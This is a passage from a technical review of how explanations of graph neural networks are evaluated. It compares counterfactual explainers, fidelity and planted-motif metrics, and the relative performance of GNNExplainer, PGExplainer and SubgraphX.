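Such false counterfactuals can be common. *Beyond Edge Deletion*, the later paper that introduced XPlore, tested CF-GNNExplainer on 5,000 graphs, some with cycles and some without. CF-GNNExplainer changed the GNN's prediction for 50.04% of them, all of which were trees. Deleting edges from a tree cannot create a cycle, so all of these counterfactuals were false. The method never changed the prediction for a graph with cycles, where deleting edges could have produced a true counterfactual.

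CF², the explainer by Tan and colleagues, had the same success rate, and it seems to have deleted every edge of every tree. *Beyond Edge Deletion* measures the size of an edit relative to the number of structural elements in the original graph, and the average for CF² was 0.491, with no variation. A tree with 28 nodes, the average size in this dataset, has 27 edges, so deleting all of them gives 27/(28 + 27) = 0.491. The GNN had classified all the test graphs correctly, yet it apparently labelled 28 isolated nodes as a graph with cycles.

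Different settings might have produced smaller edits, though no deletion could have produced a true counterfactual. The result is still a fact about the GNN that a developer would want to know, but it does not show what would have to change for the graph to contain a cycle.

### Counterfactuals that add edges

The obvious answer is to let the explainer add edges as well as delete them. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that deletion-only methods can return only subgraphs of the input, and argues that larger graphs can also be useful explanations. Methods differ in how they choose the additions. According to *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), C2Explainer allows only edges from a larger graph specified in advance. That paper's own method uses link prediction, which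 estimates which missing edges are likely to exist and so should favour plausible additions. *ATEX-CF* (2026) instead chooses additions and deletions using a strategy from adversarial attacks, so it is especially important to check whether the true class has changed.

XPlore builds on CF-GNNExplainer, which multiplies each entry of the adjacency matrix by a mask value. A missing edge therefore stays at 0, and its mask value has no gradient. XPlore makes the adjacency matrix adjustable, so gradient descent can add missing edges. It also multiplies each node feature by an adjustable number. XPlore changed the prediction for 100% of the graphs in the tree-and-cycle dataset. On the smaller MUTAG dataset, it changed the prediction for 67.55% of the graphs, compared with 10.11% for CF-GNNExplainer.

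The edits are often far from minimal. Adding any missing edge to a tree creates a cycle, so one edge is enough for a true counterfactual. In a tree with 28 nodes, that edit has a size of 1/55, or 0.018. XPlore's average edit size over the whole dataset was 2.708, equivalent to about 149 changes in a 28-node tree. On two other datasets, the average exceeded 7.

XPlore's starting values may contribute to this. It sets each missing edge to 0 plus a little random noise and, according to the method section, includes any edge whose value is at least 0. Noise alone would then add about half of the missing edges at the first step. A code listing in the appendix uses a cut-off of 0.5 instead, which would leave nearly all of them out.

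The feature edits raise a different problem, because they can give atoms codes that no real atom has. *Beyond Edge Deletion* describes each atom as having a 1 in the column for its element and 0 in the others. Multiplication can turn that 1 into 0.4 or 1.3, but it leaves every 0 unchanged, so it can never turn a carbon atom into a nitrogen atom. The feature edits raise XPlore's success rate on MUTAG from 45.7% to 67.55%. The paper also acknowledges that XPlore's molecules may break the rules of chemical bonding, because the method uses no chemical knowledge.

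To check for distribution shift, *Beyond Edge Deletion* converts each counterfactual and its original into vectors using ten graph-embedding methods that are independent of the GNN, then averages the cosine similarities. In the plots, XPlore's counterfactuals are generally more similar to the originals than competitors' edits of the same size. The paper interprets this as a sign that XPlore relies less on unfamiliar graphs.

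But similarity to the original is a questionable measure of success for a method that is supposed to move a graph into another class, since an adversarial example can also be almost identical to the original. Similarity to real graphs of the new class would be more relevant, and the paper examines this in two-dimensional plots of one embedding. CF-GNNExplainer's edited trees usually remain among the trees, while XPlore's often land among the cycles. This check can fail too, as the embedding once placed a tree edited by CF-GNNExplainer among the cycles, although the edited graph could not have contained a cycle.

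*Beyond Edge Deletion* concedes that distribution shift still affects XPlore. It attributes this to the GNN's limited expressive power and lack of training against adversarial inputs, and suggests that a more robust GNN could reduce the effect. This could help developers who have yet to choose a model, but replacing a GNN already in use would mean explaining a different model's predictions.

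## Testing an explanation with the same kind of edit

Researchers usually rank explainers by fidelity, a score that compares the GNN's prediction on the original graph with its prediction on an edited one. The test often makes the same kind of edit as the explainer, so an artefact of the edit that distorted the explanation can also raise the explainer's score.

Some alternatives measure faithfulness to the model, or whether an explanation identifies what this particular GNN used. Others measure whether it identifies what in the data determines the correct label. When a GNN gets the right answer for the wrong reason, an explanation that passes one kind of test should fail the other.

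### Fidelity and sparsity

Let $P(G)$ be the probability that the GNN gives to its original prediction on the full graph $G$, and let $S$ be the explanation subgraph. Fidelity has two common versions:

$$\text{by removal:}\quad P(G)-P(G\setminus S)\qquad\qquad \text{by keeping:}\quad P(G)-P(S)$$

In *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), high fidelity by removal means that the explanation was necessary, and low fidelity by keeping means that it was sufficient. The survey also combines the two into one score, the harmonic mean of fidelity by removal and one minus fidelity by keeping.

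Larger explanations tend to do better on both versions, so researchers also report sparsity, the share of the graph left out of the explanation. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) finds that most evaluations rely on fidelity and sparsity, but omits sparsity from its own framework because that metric favors brevity over faithfulness. It also warns that fidelity scores are unreliable across different GNNs because their outputs can have different scales.

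Papers use the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity− inconsistently. Fidelity+ usually refers to removing features and Fidelity− to keeping them. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as adding the highest-ranked features to an empty input, and *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* equates fidelity+ with sufficiency.

Even with clear names, the score depends on details of the edit. The classifier that recognises trees by their ends gives the six-node cycle a $P(\text{cycle})$ of 0.731. If the explanation consists of five of the six edges, keeping only those edges leaves a row of six nodes with a $P(\text{cycle})$ of 0.269, so fidelity by keeping is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462.

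Removing the five edges leaves one edge and four isolated nodes. If the isolated nodes stay in the graph, each adds 2 to the classifier's sum, the probability of "cycle" falls to about 0.0001, and fidelity by removal is 0.731. If the test drops them, only one pair of nodes remains, the probability is 0.269, and fidelity by removal is 0.462. The combined score is 0.62 with the isolated nodes and 0.50 without them, although the explanation and the GNN are the same.

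| Explanation | Sparsity | By removal, isolated nodes kept | By removal, isolated nodes dropped | By keeping, isolated nodes kept | By keeping, isolated nodes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 0.83 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| Three edges in a row | 0.50 | 0.724 | 0.462 | 0.724 | 0.462 |
| Every other edge | 0.50 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| Five edges in a row | 0.17 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.462 |

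Another version of fidelity checks only whether the predicted label changes. It would give every explanation in the table the same score, because each edit changes the label from "cycle" to "tree". *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) criticises this version for missing moderate changes in the GNN's output.

Papers also differ in how they remove information and how much they remove. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) sets the features of important nodes to zero instead of deleting anything. It notes that the metrics require a threshold for importance, and that the literature does not specify one.

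### Why the test can reward an artefact

A perturbation-based explainer chooses a subgraph based on how the GNN responds to an edited graph. Fidelity measures the same GNN's response to an edited graph. If both use the same kind of edit, the test mostly checks how well the explainer optimised its objective. It cannot show that the objective was meaningful, because any artefact in the GNN's response affects both the choice of subgraph and the fidelity score.

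Suppose an explainer looks for the three edges of the cycle in the table with the highest fidelity by removal, and the test drops isolated nodes. The explainer will choose every other edge (0.724) over three edges in a row (0.462). All six edges play the same role in the cycle, so none is a better reason for the prediction than another. The chosen set scores higher only because removing it breaks the cycle into three pieces. An independent researcher who repeated the test would find the same set best every time.

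A soft mask can score nominally better than the original graph, which has a perfect score of 0. For the row of six nodes, halving every edge weight raised the probability of "tree" from 0.731 to 0.998. If the test uses the mask directly, fidelity by keeping is −0.27, and lower scores count as better. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) takes the absolute difference in its version of the score, which avoids rewarding the mask for this increase. Taking the absolute difference does not help when an artefact merely replaces evidence that the mask has removed.

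An explainer's objective often overlaps with the test used to evaluate it. GNNExplainer's loss falls whenever the probability on the kept part rises, so minimising it also minimises fidelity by keeping on the soft edited graph. The explainer in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) includes fidelity itself in its search objective, along with terms for interpretability and for similarity to the explanations of perturbed copies of the graph. Optimising fidelity is reasonable if fidelity is the right definition of a good explanation, but a good fidelity score is then no longer independent evidence that the explanation is good.

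Testing an explanation with a different kind of edit would be less circular, but each kind introduces its own artefacts. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) argues that distribution shift is especially severe in removal-based fidelity tests, because training never includes graphs with the explanation removed. It adds that fidelity can favour redundant explanations.

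Measurements on trained GNNs suggest that the problem is large. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph that a GNN correctly classified as containing a house. The GNN assigned "house" a probability of 0.21 when given the house alone, but 0.70 when given another subgraph with less of the relevant structure. Across the synthetic dataset that the graph came from, the average probability of the correct class was 0.958 for full graphs and 0.438 for the planted motifs alone.

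Amara and colleagues scored three artificial explainers alongside real ones. "Truth" returns the accepted explanation, "Inverse" reverses its importance values, and "Random" assigns values at random. In the keeping test, Random scored best on BA-2motifs, and Inverse scored best on a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs. The top three methods also changed on five of six datasets when the test deleted unselected edges and nodes instead of giving the edges zero weight.

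These results may occur because the GNN is responding to unfamiliar graphs or because it does not rely on the accepted explanation. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity cannot distinguish between these two causes.

### Planted motifs as the correct answer

Comparing explanations with a planted motif avoids running the GNN on an edited graph during the test. The motif determines the label by construction, so the score measures whether an explanation is true of the data. It measures faithfulness to the GNN only if the GNN uses the whole motif and nothing else.

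Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made the objection in the title of their 2021 paper, *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong*. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, cite it to support the point that a GNN may reach high accuracy through a spurious correlation. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* calls the comparison with planted motifs unprincipled and potentially misleading.

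Himmelhuber and colleagues tested the objection on BA-Shapes by comparing the entropy of a graph convolutional network's prediction when the network received the house, the whole computation graph, or only the node being classified.

| Node being classified | House alone | Whole computation graph | Node alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Shoulder | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
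| Bottom | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the complete house was hardly better than the node alone. For left shoulder nodes, either the square or the triangle within the house nearly always led to the correct prediction, with about the same entropy as the complete house. An explainer that returned only the triangle could therefore explain the GNN correctly and still get a lower score for omitting the rest of the house.

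To fix this, they try several motifs around each node and treat the one with the lowest entropy and the best accuracy as the correct answer. This adapts the answer to the GNN, but running the GNN on isolated subgraphs brings back the circularity.

A minimal subgraph that identifies the class can still be a poor explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, and proves that on some tasks such a subgraph has a faithfulness of zero. In the earlier GNN with two interchangeable edges, for example, either edge alone is sufficient, but removing it changes nothing, so its necessity, and therefore its faithfulness, is 0. Reporting both edges would be more complete, although one is enough to identify the class.

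AUC, the usual score for the match, has a separate weakness. When motif edges are rare, it can be high even if the top-ranked edges are wrong. Suppose a computation graph has six motif edges and 300 others. If an explainer ranks six wrong edges first and the six motif edges next, each motif edge still outranks 294 of the 300 others. The AUC is therefore 0.98, even though an explanation made of the top six edges would contain no motif edges.

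Himmelhuber and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the highly ranked edges are correct. That area is about 0.35 in the example. For GNNExplainer's explanations of shoulder nodes, the AUC was 0.98 but the precision-recall area was 0.51.

They also object to choosing the size of an explanation from the known size of the motif, because a user with real data would not know it. On Tree-Cycles, increasing the size from six edges to 20 raised the share of correct edges recovered from 52% to 97%. They recommend searching for the threshold on separate data and checking that the final subgraph keeps the original label.

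### Retraining on the edited graphs

GInX-Eval deals with unfamiliar edited graphs by training the GNN on them. Amara and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work on image classifiers:

1. An explainer ranks the edges of every graph.
2. The test deletes the top 10% of edges from every training and test graph.
3. It fine-tunes the GNN on the edited training graphs.
4. It measures accuracy on the edited test graphs, then repeats the process with larger shares removed.

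The GInX score is one minus the test accuracy. A high score means that the GNN could not recover the labels from what remained, so the deleted edges were informative. A second score, EdgeRank, checks their order:

$$\text{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,0.1,\ldots,0.8}(1-t)\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big]$$

A 0.2 increase in error contributes 0.2 if it occurs as the first 10% of the edges are removed, but only 0.1 if it occurs between 50% and 60% removal.

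Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on a synthetic dataset with houses and grids. Without fine-tuning, the GNN lost accuracy under all three artificial explainers, including Inverse, which deletes the irrelevant edges first. With fine-tuning, the GNN lost no accuracy under Inverse, but its accuracy fell sharply under Truth once 10% of the edges were gone. This is good evidence that distribution shift caused part of the original drop in accuracy.

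Fine-tuning also means that the test no longer examines the original GNN. Suppose the original GNN relies on one edge in each graph, and another edge carries the same information. When the first edge is removed, fine-tuning can teach the GNN to use the second, so its accuracy recovers and the first edge appears uninformative. An explainer that correctly identified the first edge as the one the original GNN used would get a low score. GInX-Eval therefore evaluates explanations against the data, or more precisely against what a network of this design can still learn from the remaining edges.

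Fine-tuning also allows the GNN to learn from which edges are missing. If an explainer always cuts a triangle out of one class and a path out of the other, the shape of the gap may reveal the class. Accuracy would then stay high, and the test would wrongly indicate that the deleted edges were uninformative. Jethani and colleagues described this kind of learned code.

The scores also do not always separate good explanations from bad ones. On every dataset with an accepted explanation, except Benzene, deleting edges at random reduced accuracy about as much as deleting them in the correct order. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are strongly correlated, so removing a few spoils the rest. They warn that correlations can also have the opposite effect, where accuracy does not fall until every correlated edge is gone.

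The type of removal still matters after fine-tuning. On MUTAG, Amara and colleagues report a 10% loss of accuracy when they gave 90% of the edges zero weight in the Truth order, compared with 28% when they deleted them. They infer that a GNN can learn from edges with zero weight. In another passage, however, they give the loss from deletion as 0.18. The loss without fine-tuning was 0.25, so fine-tuning appears to have helped if 0.18 is correct, but not if 28% is.

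GInX-Eval takes a lot of compute because each explainer needs a new round of fine-tuning at every level of removal. Amara and colleagues present it as a way to check other metrics and accepted explanations, rather than as a routine score.

### Averaging over small random edits

Another approach leaves the GNN unchanged and makes the edits smaller. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) test the effect of removing the explanation by deleting each of its edges with a probability of 0.1. To test how well the explanation supports the prediction, they keep the whole explanation and delete each of the other edges with a probability of 0.1. They average the change in the prediction over 50 random samples. Every edited graph keeps all its nodes, including any left without edges.

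The two probabilities control a trade-off. Deleting everything on one side gives ordinary fidelity, with its full distribution shift. Deleting nothing removes the shift but always gives a score of 0.

For the five-edge explanation of the six-node cycle, the robust removal score is

$$0.328\times0.462+0.073\times0.684+0.008\times0.724+\cdots\approx0.21$$

where the terms cover one, two and three deleted edges. If the test dropped isolated nodes, the score would be about 0.20. The convention that shifted ordinary fidelity from 0.731 to 0.462 now hardly matters, because small edits rarely isolate a node.

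Realistic edits still introduce evidence, however. About 73% of the robust score comes from deleting a single edge, which gives the cycle two ends that the classifier treats as evidence of a tree. The explanation's size also still affects the score. A one-edge explanation scores only 0.046 because the test usually leaves that edge unchanged, although the edge is no less important than any of the other five. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not account for size and that the whole graph still gets the best possible result.

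To test the scores, they damaged correct explanations by different amounts and checked whether a score got worse as the explanation moved further from the planted motif. They kept the share of added irrelevant edges fixed within each comparison so that size would not distort the result. The table gives rank correlations for fidelity by removal, where −1 is ideal.

| GNN | Dataset | Ordinary fidelity | Robust fidelity |
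|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| Graph convolutional network | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 |
| Graph convolutional network | BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 |
| Graph convolutional network | MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| Graph isomorphism network | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Graph isomorphism network | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph isomorphism network | BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 |
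| Graph isomorphism network | MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Robust fidelity ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases and in exactly the reverse order in one, the graph isomorphism network on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this network generalised poorly. If so, the score may have described the network accurately. Robust fidelity uses the original GNN and is meant to measure faithfulness to it, but the experiment judges the score by agreement with the motif, which is a property of the data.

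Zheng and colleagues also report that AUC agrees perfectly with the distance from the motif, and conclude that this verifies AUC as a metric. But both use the same motif as their reference, so their agreement is not evidence about the GNN.

Their theory distinguishes explaining a task from explaining a classifier. A subgraph explains a task if the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the correct label, and it explains a classifier if the rest adds almost no information about the classifier's output. A classifier that always gives the same answer is therefore trivially explainable, even when the task is not.

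Zheng and colleagues prove that the two kinds of explanation come together as the error rate approaches zero, provided that a subgraph which explains one graph also explains any other graph containing it. With two classes and an error rate of $\epsilon$, a subgraph that fully explains the classifier can omit at most

$$h(\epsilon)=-\epsilon\log_2\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of information about the correct label. At an error rate of 5%, this is 0.29 bits. For the MUTAG network in the STORE experiments, which was wrong on 22.9% of test molecules, it is 0.78 bits. Two equally common classes carry only 1 bit of information, so the theorem gives little reason to treat the correct explanation of MUTAG as the reason for that network's predictions.

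Another proof concerns when robust fidelity ranks explanations correctly. It assumes that a GNN becomes less reliable the more edges separate an edited graph from the nearest typical graph. But a single edge can matter more than this assumes. In the clique example from Faber and colleagues, deleting one edge split the graph and probably disrupted the prediction, even though restoring that edge would have made the graph typical again.

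### Completing the subgraph before testing it

Wu and colleagues propose a deconfounded evaluation that adds plausible context to an explanation before the GNN makes a prediction from it. They describe distribution shift as a confounder, which affects both the subgraph under test and the prediction and so distorts the apparent link between them. To address this, they insert a surrogate between the subgraph and the prediction, a generated graph that contains the subgraph and resembles the training data.

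In practice, a generator produces many surrogates $S^*_1,\ldots,S^*_n$ for an explanation $S$, and the score is the GNN's average probability for the original prediction:

$$\text{score}(S)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(\hat y\mid S^*_k)$$

The generator is a variational autoencoder that learns to predict missing edges. Wu and colleagues also train a second network to distinguish generated graphs from real ones, which encourages the generator to produce realistic graphs. A further loss makes the internal representations of graphs from the same class more similar.

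In one example, the explanation for a negative sentence included "weak" and a link between "n't" and "funny". The GNN gave this subgraph alone a 0.385 probability of being negative, but the average over 50 surrogates was 0.913.

Wu and colleagues then ranked six explainers and compared each ranking with a reference. The reference was the share of correct edges for the synthetic graphs and the digits, and the choices of 70 volunteers for the sentences.

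| Dataset | Rank correlation, ordinary test | Rank correlation, deconfounded test |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs with three motifs | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.657 | 0.714 |

With six explainers, 0.943 means that only two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places. The results for individual explanations are much weaker. For GNNExplainer on the digits, the correlation between the score and the share of correct edges rose from −0.11 to 0.17. The test may therefore identify which explainer is better on average but not which explanation of a single graph is better.

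The surrogates also correct only part of the shift. On the synthetic graphs, completing the correct motif raised the average probability of the correct class from 0.438 to 0.603, still far below the 0.958 for the full graphs. One reason may be that the generator can add edges only among the explanation's nodes. A five-node house remains a five-node graph, so the surrogate cannot restore the size of the original graph.

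The generator can also add class evidence that the explanation lacks. According to the method section, its encoder receives the full graph as well as the explanation, so information from the discarded part can reach the surrogate. The loss that brings graphs of the same class together could also lead the generator to add features typical of that class. A rise from 0.385 to 0.913 could therefore reflect evidence already in the explanation, evidence the generator added, or both.

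The score is meant to measure faithfulness, since the original GNN makes every prediction. But the reference rankings measure agreement with planted motifs, digit shapes and human judgement, so they do not show that the score measures faithfulness.

### Scoring explanations by generalisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed the Explanation-Generalization Score in 2026 to measure whether explanations help train a better GNN. They reason that the true cause of a label should remain useful when other properties of the graphs change. If an explanation identifies that cause, a GNN that relies mainly on it should do better on unfamiliar data.

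They divide each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, train on one part and test on the others. They then train a second GNN with an extra penalty whenever its output is sensitive to nodes outside the explanation. The score is the relative gain in accuracy:

$$\text{EGS}=\frac{\text{accuracy with guidance}-\text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}}\times100\%$$

If balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, rose from 0.80 to 0.84, the score would be 5%. The full study trained 11,200 GNNs, using two synthetic and two molecular datasets, four architectures and eight explainers.

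This score is meant to measure whether an explanation reflects the process that produced the labels, which Zhang and colleagues criticise fidelity for not measuring. But it cannot replace a measure of faithfulness. If a GNN relies on a spurious feature and an explainer correctly reports it, training a second GNN to concentrate on that feature should reduce the second GNN's accuracy on new data, and the explainer would get a low or negative score.

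For graph attention networks guided by the correct explanations, the main results are all gains, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. However, Zhang and colleagues report only the largest gain from three comparisons for each part of the data. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent noise, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight. The gains of several per cent are more convincing than the smallest ones.

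They also filtered the molecular datasets, removing positive molecules that lacked the accepted causal structure and negative molecules that had it. The presence of the structure then matches the label exactly, which makes the test easier than one on the original data, where the two sometimes differ.

The method keeps the top 30% of nodes in each graph, finds the connected pattern that occurs most often, and marks every match in the positive graphs as important, rather than using an explainer's individual explanations directly. On the synthetic dataset with triangles, this pattern was often three nodes in a row, which matched almost everywhere. Every node then counted as important, so the penalty did not apply to any nodes and many explainers scored exactly zero. These zeros result from the pattern matching, not the quality of the original explanations.

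The result also depends on the new GNN. With a graph isomorphism network, guidance from the correct explanations reduced accuracy on two parts of a dataset about fluoride and carbonyl groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the expert annotations may have missed useful evidence, or that the guidance may conflict with how this architecture combines information. In either case, a negative score alone does not show that an explanation was wrong.

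## How GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX compare

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX each edit the graph differently before running the same GNN on it, so introduced evidence can affect their explanations in different ways. The times in the table are averages for 50 BBBP molecules, taken from Yuan and colleagues' paper introducing SubgraphX.

| | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
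|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a score for each edge and, optionally, each feature | a score for each edge | a set of nodes and the edges between them |
| Mask | soft | nearly discrete by design, mostly soft at the 2020 temperatures | discrete |
| Edited graphs during the search | one graph with fractional edges at each step | random graphs, most of them with fractional edges | graphs with every edge in place and some nodes blank |
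| Replacement value | zero for edges; sampled values (2019 paper) or zero (PyTorch Geometric) for features | zero | zero for every feature of a blank node |
| Access to the GNN | gradients | gradients and node representations | predictions only |
| Training beforehand | none | one shared network for each GNN | none |
| Time per new graph | 16.2 s | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 77.8 s |
| Connected result | only if the user keeps a single component | only if the user keeps a single component | always |
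| Numerical introduced evidence | high, from fractional edges | high at the 2020 temperatures, lower at low ones | no fractional edges, but blank nodes may have values that the data never contains |
| Structural introduced evidence | weights near 0 act like deletions, and thresholding deletes edges outright | the same as for GNNExplainer | low during scoring, higher if the GNN then receives the reported subgraph alone |

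Fractional edges are probably not the main reason explanations go wrong, because SubgraphX never uses them and still doesn't do best in most independent tests. It does well on some graph-classification tasks but no better than guessing on other tasks.

### Scores on planted motifs

Longa and colleagues ran all three explainers, along with nine others, on eight GNN architectures. Four of their six datasets are for graph classification. In Grid, half the graphs contain a three-by-three grid. In Grid-House, one class contains a grid or a house and the other contains both. In Stars, the GNN has to count 16-node stars, and in House-Color it has to find a house whose nodes are all blue or all green. The other two, BA-Shapes and the infection benchmark, are for node classification.

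To compare edge scores with node scores, Longa and colleagues gave each node the average weight of its edges. They discarded any mask whose highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.001. They then measured the AUC for separating motif nodes from the rest, where random guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across architectures and classes, with the number of architectures that produced a usable score in brackets.

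| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.33–0.81 (5) | 0.30–0.94 (5) | 0.65–0.90 (6) |
| Grid-House, graphs with both motifs | 0.52–0.79 (5) | 0.34–0.97 (5) | 0.56–0.76 (6) |
| House-Color | 0.26–0.87 (7) | 0.03–0.99 (2) | 0.75–0.92 (8) |
| Stars | 0.10–0.87 (5) | 0.11–0.90 (5) | 0.37–0.53 (5) |
| BA-Shapes, nodes in a house | 0.61–1.00 (3) | 0.54–0.96 (1) | 0.48–0.51 (4) |

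On the first three datasets, SubgraphX was seldom the best explainer for any one GNN, but it never failed badly. This consistency gave it the best average rank of the twelve explainers on graph classification, both for matching the motif and for fidelity.

SubgraphX does much worse on Stars. It reports a single connected piece, so it cannot easily cover several separate stars, but its AUC was only 0.46 to 0.48 even on graphs with one star. A limit on the size of the explanation would not account for this either, because reporting just five nodes, all in the star, would have given an AUC of about 0.66.

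On BA-Shapes, all twelve of SubgraphX's scores (four GNNs and three classes) were within 0.02 of guessing. Twelve separate failures of the same size seem unlikely, so the cause may be the implementation or the conversion to node scores. In its original experiments, SubgraphX came close to PGExplainer on this dataset.

GNNExplainer had the best average rank on node classification, again for both measures. PGExplainer did poorly there. On BA-Shapes, its masks passed the filter for only one GNN, a GCN, although for that network it had some of the best scores in the study. With only PGExplainer's selection as input, the GCN gave the correct class a probability 0.35 higher than on the full graph for nodes at the bottom of a house, and 0.15 higher for those at the top. (The appendix labels these figures as combined fidelity, but they match the sufficiency scores in the text.)

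Longa and colleagues interpret such increases as a sign that the mask has filtered out unnecessary parts of the graph. An artefact of the edit could produce the same increase. The first interpretation is more plausible here because PGExplainer had also found the house, with AUC scores of 0.96 and 0.93.

### Scores on real data

Real graphs have no planted motif, but researchers can add evidence and check whether a GNN uses it. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) took nodes that a GNN had misclassified, connected each one to ten training nodes of its correct class, and retrained the GNN. If the prediction then became correct, the new edges were probably responsible, so a good explanation should include the ten new neighbours.

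On the citation network Cora, GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes included 84% of these added neighbours for a GCN and 88% for a graph attention network. A plain gradient method found 46% and 58%. ZORRO found 80% and 83%, but it reported 40 to 45 nodes. GNNExplainer also found every added neighbour for a GIN, though that result is based on only six nodes. These results are the best evidence that GNNExplainer can find what a GNN used, because the changed predictions show which neighbours the GNN used.

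GNNExplainer did less well on the benchmark's other tests. One of them, ZORRO's own test, replaces unselected features with random values. On three citation networks, GNNExplainer preserved the label in 51% to 73% of cases, a plain gradient method in 15% to 43%, and ZORRO in 96% to 97%. However, ZORRO optimises this measure, and the same four people wrote the ZORRO and benchmark papers.

On a set of movie reviews represented as graphs of words, GNNExplainer was among the worst methods. For a GCN, keeping only the words GNNExplainer ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.56, and removing them had practically no effect. With the plain gradient method, the drops were 0.02 and 0.39. Rathee and colleagues suggest that the test put GNNExplainer at a disadvantage because it used only the word scores, which GNNExplainer had learned together with a feature mask.

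The methods look even worse when compared with random explanations. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) tested GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and five other methods on nine real datasets. They kept the top 25% of edges or features and measured how much the GNN's output probabilities changed, for the original node and for slightly altered copies of it. Smaller changes are better.

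On a credit default dataset, GNNExplainer scored 0.021, PGExplainer 0.028 and a random choice of edges 0.020 (lower is better). Since even random edges scored well, the GNN may hardly have used the edges, which would leave an edge explainer little to find. This reason does not apply to the citation network Ogbn-arxiv, where random edges scored much worse, at 0.431. GNNExplainer did no better than random there, at 0.430, while PGExplainer scored 0.338.

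Random edges had the lowest score on most of the nine datasets, possibly because many GNNs average over a node's neighbours. Keeping a random quarter of the neighbours tends to leave that average near its original value, whereas a selection that strongly favours one label shifts it. If this is the reason, the random baseline would do well because it causes less distribution shift, even though it explains nothing.

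The most recent figures come from *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing method, SeeExplainer. This method divides a graph into clusters and measures the effect of removing each one. Chen, Xia and colleagues ran GNNExplainer and PGExplainer themselves as baselines but did not include SubgraphX. Their score is fidelity by removal minus fidelity by keeping, averaged over explanations that leave out 50% to 90% of the graph. The table averages their results over ten datasets, in percentage points.

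| GNN | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SeeExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 9.4 | 9.1 | 68.9 |
| GCN | 7.6 | 6.6 | 66.5 |

GNNExplainer beat PGExplainer in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and GNN, but the average gap was small. SeeExplainer's very large lead calls for more caution, because its explanations may have been larger than those of the other methods, which had to leave out up to 90% of the graph. SeeExplainer has no size setting, and its fidelity hardly changed between sparsity levels, so it probably returned the same subgraph each time.

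The GCN results for one of the baselines may also be wrong. GNNExplainer and DeepLIFT, an unrelated method, scored within 0.7 points of each other on all ten datasets with the GCNs, but differed by 29 points on MUTAG with the GINs. The paper also defines the GNN's output as its score for the true label, which is often not the label the GNN predicted. On ENZYMES, the two GNNs predicted the true label only 40% and 34% of the time.

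### Why the rankings reverse

Changing the GNN alone can reverse the ranking of the three explainers. The table gives Longa and colleagues' results for Grid-House graphs that contain both motifs. Fidelity here combines sufficiency and necessity, and higher is better.

| GNN | GNNExplainer AUC | PGExplainer AUC | SubgraphX AUC | GNNExplainer fidelity | PGExplainer fidelity | SubgraphX fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
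| GCN | 0.544 | 0.756 | 0.706 | 0.566 | 0.784 | 0.680 |
| GIN | 0.782 | 0.336 | 0.757 | 0.729 | 0.186 | 0.637 |
| GCN with hierarchical pooling | 0.653 | 0.968 | 0.752 | 0.608 | 0.661 | 0.524 |

By both measures, PGExplainer is best and GNNExplainer worst on the GCN, and the order is reversed on the GIN. The GCN classified 97% of the test graphs correctly and the GIN 100%, so poor training cannot explain the reversal. PGExplainer varies the most, possibly because it scores each edge from the GNN's node representations and therefore depends on how a particular architecture encodes a motif.

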